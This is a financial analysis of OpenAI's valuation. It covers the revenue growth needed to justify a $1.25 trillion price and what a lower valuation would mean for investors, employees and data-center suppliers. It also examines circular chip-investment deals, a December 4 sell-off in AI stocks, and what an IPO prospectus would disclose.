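If OpenAI's revenue grows by 20% a year from its current $50 billion, a buyer who wants to earn 15% a year should pay about $850 billion for the company. That is almost a third less than investors paid in November, though close to what they paid in March. Suppliers face a different risk because they have borrowed money and built data centers expecting OpenAI to grow enough to pay for them.

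### The growth that $1.25 trillion requires

Suppose an investor buys OpenAI shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, keeps them for three years and wants a return of 15% a year. The valuation then has to reach $1.25 trillion × 1.15³, or about $1.9 trillion. The November price was 25 times OpenAI's annualized revenue. Such multiples tend to shrink as a company gets larger and its growth slows, so assume that buyers in late 2029 will pay 15 times revenue. OpenAI would then need annualized revenue of about $127 billion:

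required growth = (127 / 50)^(1/3) − 1 = 36% a year

The table gives the results for other growth rates, with the same multiple of 15.

| Growth per year | Annualized revenue after three years | Valuation | Yearly return on $1.25 trillion | Price today that would return 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 billion | $750 billion | −16% | $493 billion |
| 20% | $86 billion | $1.30 trillion | +1% | $852 billion |
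| 36% | $127 billion | $1.90 trillion | +15% | $1.25 trillion |
| 50% | $169 billion | $2.53 trillion | +27% | $1.66 trillion |

Growth of 20% would be strong for most companies, but it would leave the November buyer with almost no gain. To earn 15%, the buyer would need to buy at OpenAI's March valuation.

The autumn stall has already made the target harder to reach. Starting from $50 billion, annualized revenue has to grow 36% a year. If it had been $62.5 billion at the end of November, as OpenAI apparently planned, 27% a year would have been enough.

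Slower growth usually lowers the multiple too. If OpenAI grew by only 20% a year, buyers in 2029 might pay 10 times revenue, which would value the company at $864 billion and leave the November investor with a 31% loss. If OpenAI issued 10% more shares over the three years, to pay staff or raise money, the required revenue growth would rise to about 41% a year.

If OpenAI meets its forecast for 2027, its annualized revenue will pass $127 billion by about September of that year, more than two years early. Anyone who believes the forecast should therefore consider a $1.25 trillion valuation cheap. The disagreement over OpenAI's price is mostly about whether its growth will resume.

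### The investors of March and November

At a valuation of $852 billion, an OpenAI share would be worth about $676. The investors who paid $992.06 a share in November would lose 32%, or $3.5 billion of the $11 billion they invested, while those who paid $687.69 in March would lose less than 2%.

The March investors have more to lose on paper. Their $122 billion of shares is worth about $176 billion at the November price, and that $54 billion gain would disappear. But they need less revenue growth, about 24% a year from now on, to earn 15% a year from March 2026 until late 2029 at the same multiple of 15.

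### SoftBank, Microsoft and other large holders

The table shows estimates of what three of OpenAI's largest backers own. The estimates assume that Amazon and Nvidia bought all their shares at the March price, and exclude anything they held before.

| Holder | Amount paid | Approximate stake | Value at $1.25 trillion | Value at $852 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | $64.6 billion | 13% | $163 billion | $111 billion |
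| Amazon | $50 billion | 5.8% | $72 billion | $49 billion |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | 3.5% | $43 billion | $30 billion |

A lower price would affect SoftBank's results first. The company revalues its OpenAI shares every quarter and counts any change as a gain or loss, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*. So far this has raised its profits. In the first three months of 2026, the unit that holds the stake had an investment gain of 3.1 trillion yen, or about $20 billion. OpenAI's rising value was the main driver of the group's performance over the past year, according to The Standard's *SoftBank records US12 billion fourth quarter profit*. If SoftBank valued its shares at the November price and then had to cut them to $852 billion, it would lose about $52 billion, more than two and a half times that gain. No cash would leave the company, but SoftBank borrowed to buy part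 of the stake, and lenders would charge more for new loans if its OpenAI shares had lost a third of their value.

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025, and new shares have probably reduced that since. It has used the equity method, which means it records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss. It can also record a gain when OpenAI sells new shares for more than the stake is worth in Microsoft's books. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI added $207 million to Microsoft's net income in the September quarter, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier. OpenAI itself lost far more in the later quarter, so gains from its share sales probably offset Microsoft's part of the loss. If OpenAI made fewer sales at rising prices, its losses would reduce Microsoft's net income again. Microsoft can bear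 that more easily than SoftBank, since even a 27% stake would be worth less than a tenth of Microsoft's market value, which was $3.94 trillion in early November.

American companies generally revalue a small stake in a private business when they see a new sale of similar shares or signs that the stake has lost value. Amazon and Nvidia may therefore report gains from the November round, and losses if OpenAI later sells shares for less.

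Large holders also have a reason to support the price. Suppose an investor with $160 billion of OpenAI shares buys another $1 billion at a price that is 25% too high. It overpays by $200 million but puts off a $32 billion write-down. A funding round filled by existing investors is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's value. Faisal reported that an adviser told the Financial Times there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors in the current round.

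### Employees

OpenAI's employees have less choice about their exposure to the company than its investors do. Their salaries and much of their savings depend on it, and they can sell shares only when OpenAI arranges a sale. Those who sold in August received about $688 a share. Shares that employees kept were worth 44% more at the November price, but they may not be able to sell them before the IPO.

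An employee who received $1 million of shares at $992 each would have about $682,000 at a valuation of $852 billion. Someone who received shares a year ago, when the price was equivalent to about $471, would still have a large gain. Companies usually value employees' common shares below the price of preferred shares, so recent recruits' losses may be a little smaller than this suggests. Tax can make a fall worse, because an employee who exercises options may owe tax on the gain at the time of exercise, even if the share price drops before the tax is due.

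At a lower share price, OpenAI would have to issue more shares to pay its staff. Its current $10 billion a year in share pay takes about 10 million new shares at $992 each, and would take nearly 15 million at $676. That would raise yearly dilution from 0.8% to 1.2%, which other shareholders would hardly notice. Losing researchers to Anthropic, whose staff can check the market price of their shares every day, would harm OpenAI much more.

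### Suppliers that depend on OpenAI's growth

As first reported in 2025, Oracle's contract with OpenAI was worth about $300 billion over roughly five years, starting in 2027. That is about $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI were worth up to $22.4 billion by late 2025. Oracle and CoreWeave both rely heavily on borrowed money. OpenAI has enough cash to pay its bills for now, so the main danger is that it will be unable to make the larger payments due from 2028.

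If OpenAI could not pay, its suppliers could rent the computers to someone else. Anthropic's growth suggests that they would find customers. But the rent might be lower, and chips lose value as newer ones come out, while the loan payments would stay the same.

Debt explains why such companies' shares react so strongly. Suppose a supplier expects a third of its future profit to come from OpenAI, and investors cut their estimate of that part by a quarter. The business loses about 8% of its value. If lenders have a claim on half of the original value, shareholders bear the entire loss, and their shares should fall by about 17%.

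Nvidia is less directly exposed because it sells many of its chips to the companies that own the data centers, which have usually paid for them long before OpenAI finishes paying rent. A weaker OpenAI would hurt Nvidia mainly by reducing future orders. But Nvidia has also guaranteed payments on OpenAI's data center project in Ohio and holds OpenAI shares, so it could lose money on the orders, the guarantee and the shares at the same time.

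### When a supplier is also an investor

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends all of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back and reports $10 billion in revenue and $7 billion in gross profit. It also keeps the shares it bought for $10 billion, so in effect it has swapped $3 billion worth of chips, measured at cost, for those shares.

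If the developer's value halves, the chipmaker's shares in it are worth $5 billion, still more than the chips cost to make. But if another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same chips, the chipmaker is $5 billion worse off than if it had sold to that customer. It also loses orders, because the developer can no longer raise money so easily.

Such deals mislead outsiders who take the $10 billion of sales as evidence of independent demand. Higher sales support the chipmaker's share price, and the chipmaker's investment supports the developer's valuation, so both can rise without any new money from users. OpenAI is in a better position than the developer in this example, because customers paid it $10 billion in the third quarter. But that covered less than half of its costs, and investors covered the rest. Nvidia and Amazon together invested $80 billion in OpenAI this year,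 and OpenAI hasn't published how much of that money it spent on their chips and cloud services.

By contrast, AMD agreed in October 2025 to let OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI installed AMD's chips and met other conditions. OpenAI therefore gains if its orders push up AMD's share price.

### The sell-off of December 4

The Wall Street Journal published its report on OpenAI's revenue late on Thursday, December 3. On Friday the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4%, and shares in OpenAI's suppliers fell much more. The figures for CoreWeave and Oracle come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026), and most of the others come from Deutscher's *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (2026).

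| Company | Connection with OpenAI | Change on December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents computing power to it | −12% |
| Nebius and IREN | Compete with CoreWeave | −11% each |
| Oracle | Provides data centers for it | −9% |
| AMD | Sells chips to it | −8% |
| Broadcom | Develops chips with it and with Google | −8% |
| Nvidia | Supplier, investor and guarantor | −8% |
| SoftBank (in Tokyo) | Owns about 13% of it | −7% |
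| Anthropic | Main rival | +4% |

Nvidia had troubles of its own. On Thursday, senators from both parties questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Nvidia chips that had ended up in China and a relationship he had not disclosed to the board. On Friday, the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for its quarterly report. Nvidia named Huang's testimony as a factor in the delay, according to *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (Combs, 2026). It also disclosed weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting, according to *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (ABC News, 2026). That disclosure came after the market had closed, so it cannot have caused Friday's fall.

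The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributes Nvidia's fall to the filing and the falls of other AI companies to OpenAI, but the share prices don't clearly support this division. AMD and Broadcom had no late report but fell about as much as Nvidia. Nebius and IREN fell almost as much as CoreWeave, so investors seem to have sold companies that rent out AI computers without much regard to who their customers were. Nvidia's problems may have hurt these companies too, because they rely on its chips.

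The best evidence that OpenAI itself affected share prices comes from Tokyo, where SoftBank was up 15% early on Friday, after the hearing, but ended the day down 7%. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to the report on OpenAI. Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave had also fallen in October, before the hearing, when OpenAI's lower revenue figure became public (*Nvidia, Oracle und CoreWeave fallen*, 2026).

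Other news contributed to the fall in stocks. Russ Mould of the investment firm AJ Bell said calls from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare to upgrade encryption quickly had already unsettled markets, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). The weak jobs report that morning probably mattered less, because more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell.

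Anthropic's shares were flat an hour before the close, when Forlini wrote, but ended 4% higher. Deutscher suggests that investors may see OpenAI's smaller funding round as good for Anthropic. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic was about to join the Nasdaq-100 index, and Inquisitr had reported the evening before that funds were expected to buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares.

### What a prospectus would add

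Investors have complained that they can see too little of OpenAI's finances, and the company's public statements show why. In November, Friar said its business had grown 70% in the third quarter, according to Ehsan, while reported revenue rose by almost 50%. Friar was probably comparing annualized revenue at the end of each quarter, but investors have to work that out themselves. If annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of September, 70% growth means it was about $29 billion at the end of June, which fits second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion.

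The S-1 would have to contain audited accounts, normally with three years of revenue and cash flow. These would show how OpenAI records sales through partners and how much cash it has. Regulators would expect OpenAI to define any annualized revenue figure it gave and to reconcile any adjusted loss with the audited accounts. The S-1 would also describe the rights attached to each class of shares and OpenAI's major contracts, although companies can black out some commercial terms.

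Investors would also learn more about the circular deals. American rules require a company to disclose significant transactions with anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. Amazon's stake is probably above 5%. Nvidia owns less of the whole company, but it bought about a quarter of the shares in the March round, so the rule would cover it if those shares count as a separate voting class.

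A prospectus is unlikely to include the $105 billion revenue forecast that much of the price depends on. The law that protects listed companies from some lawsuits over missed forecasts does not apply to IPOs, so companies usually leave forecasts out. Investors rely instead on estimates by analysts, many of whom work for the banks selling the shares.

The timing of OpenAI's IPO will affect how clearly investors can see the stall. Under the usual rules, OpenAI would need audited accounts for 2026 to list in spring 2027, but it would have to include first-quarter figures only from about mid-May. If revenue stays flat, those will be the first quarterly figures to show it. If OpenAI already knew before an April listing that growth had stopped, it would probably have to warn investors, but they would have much less detail than in a June listing.
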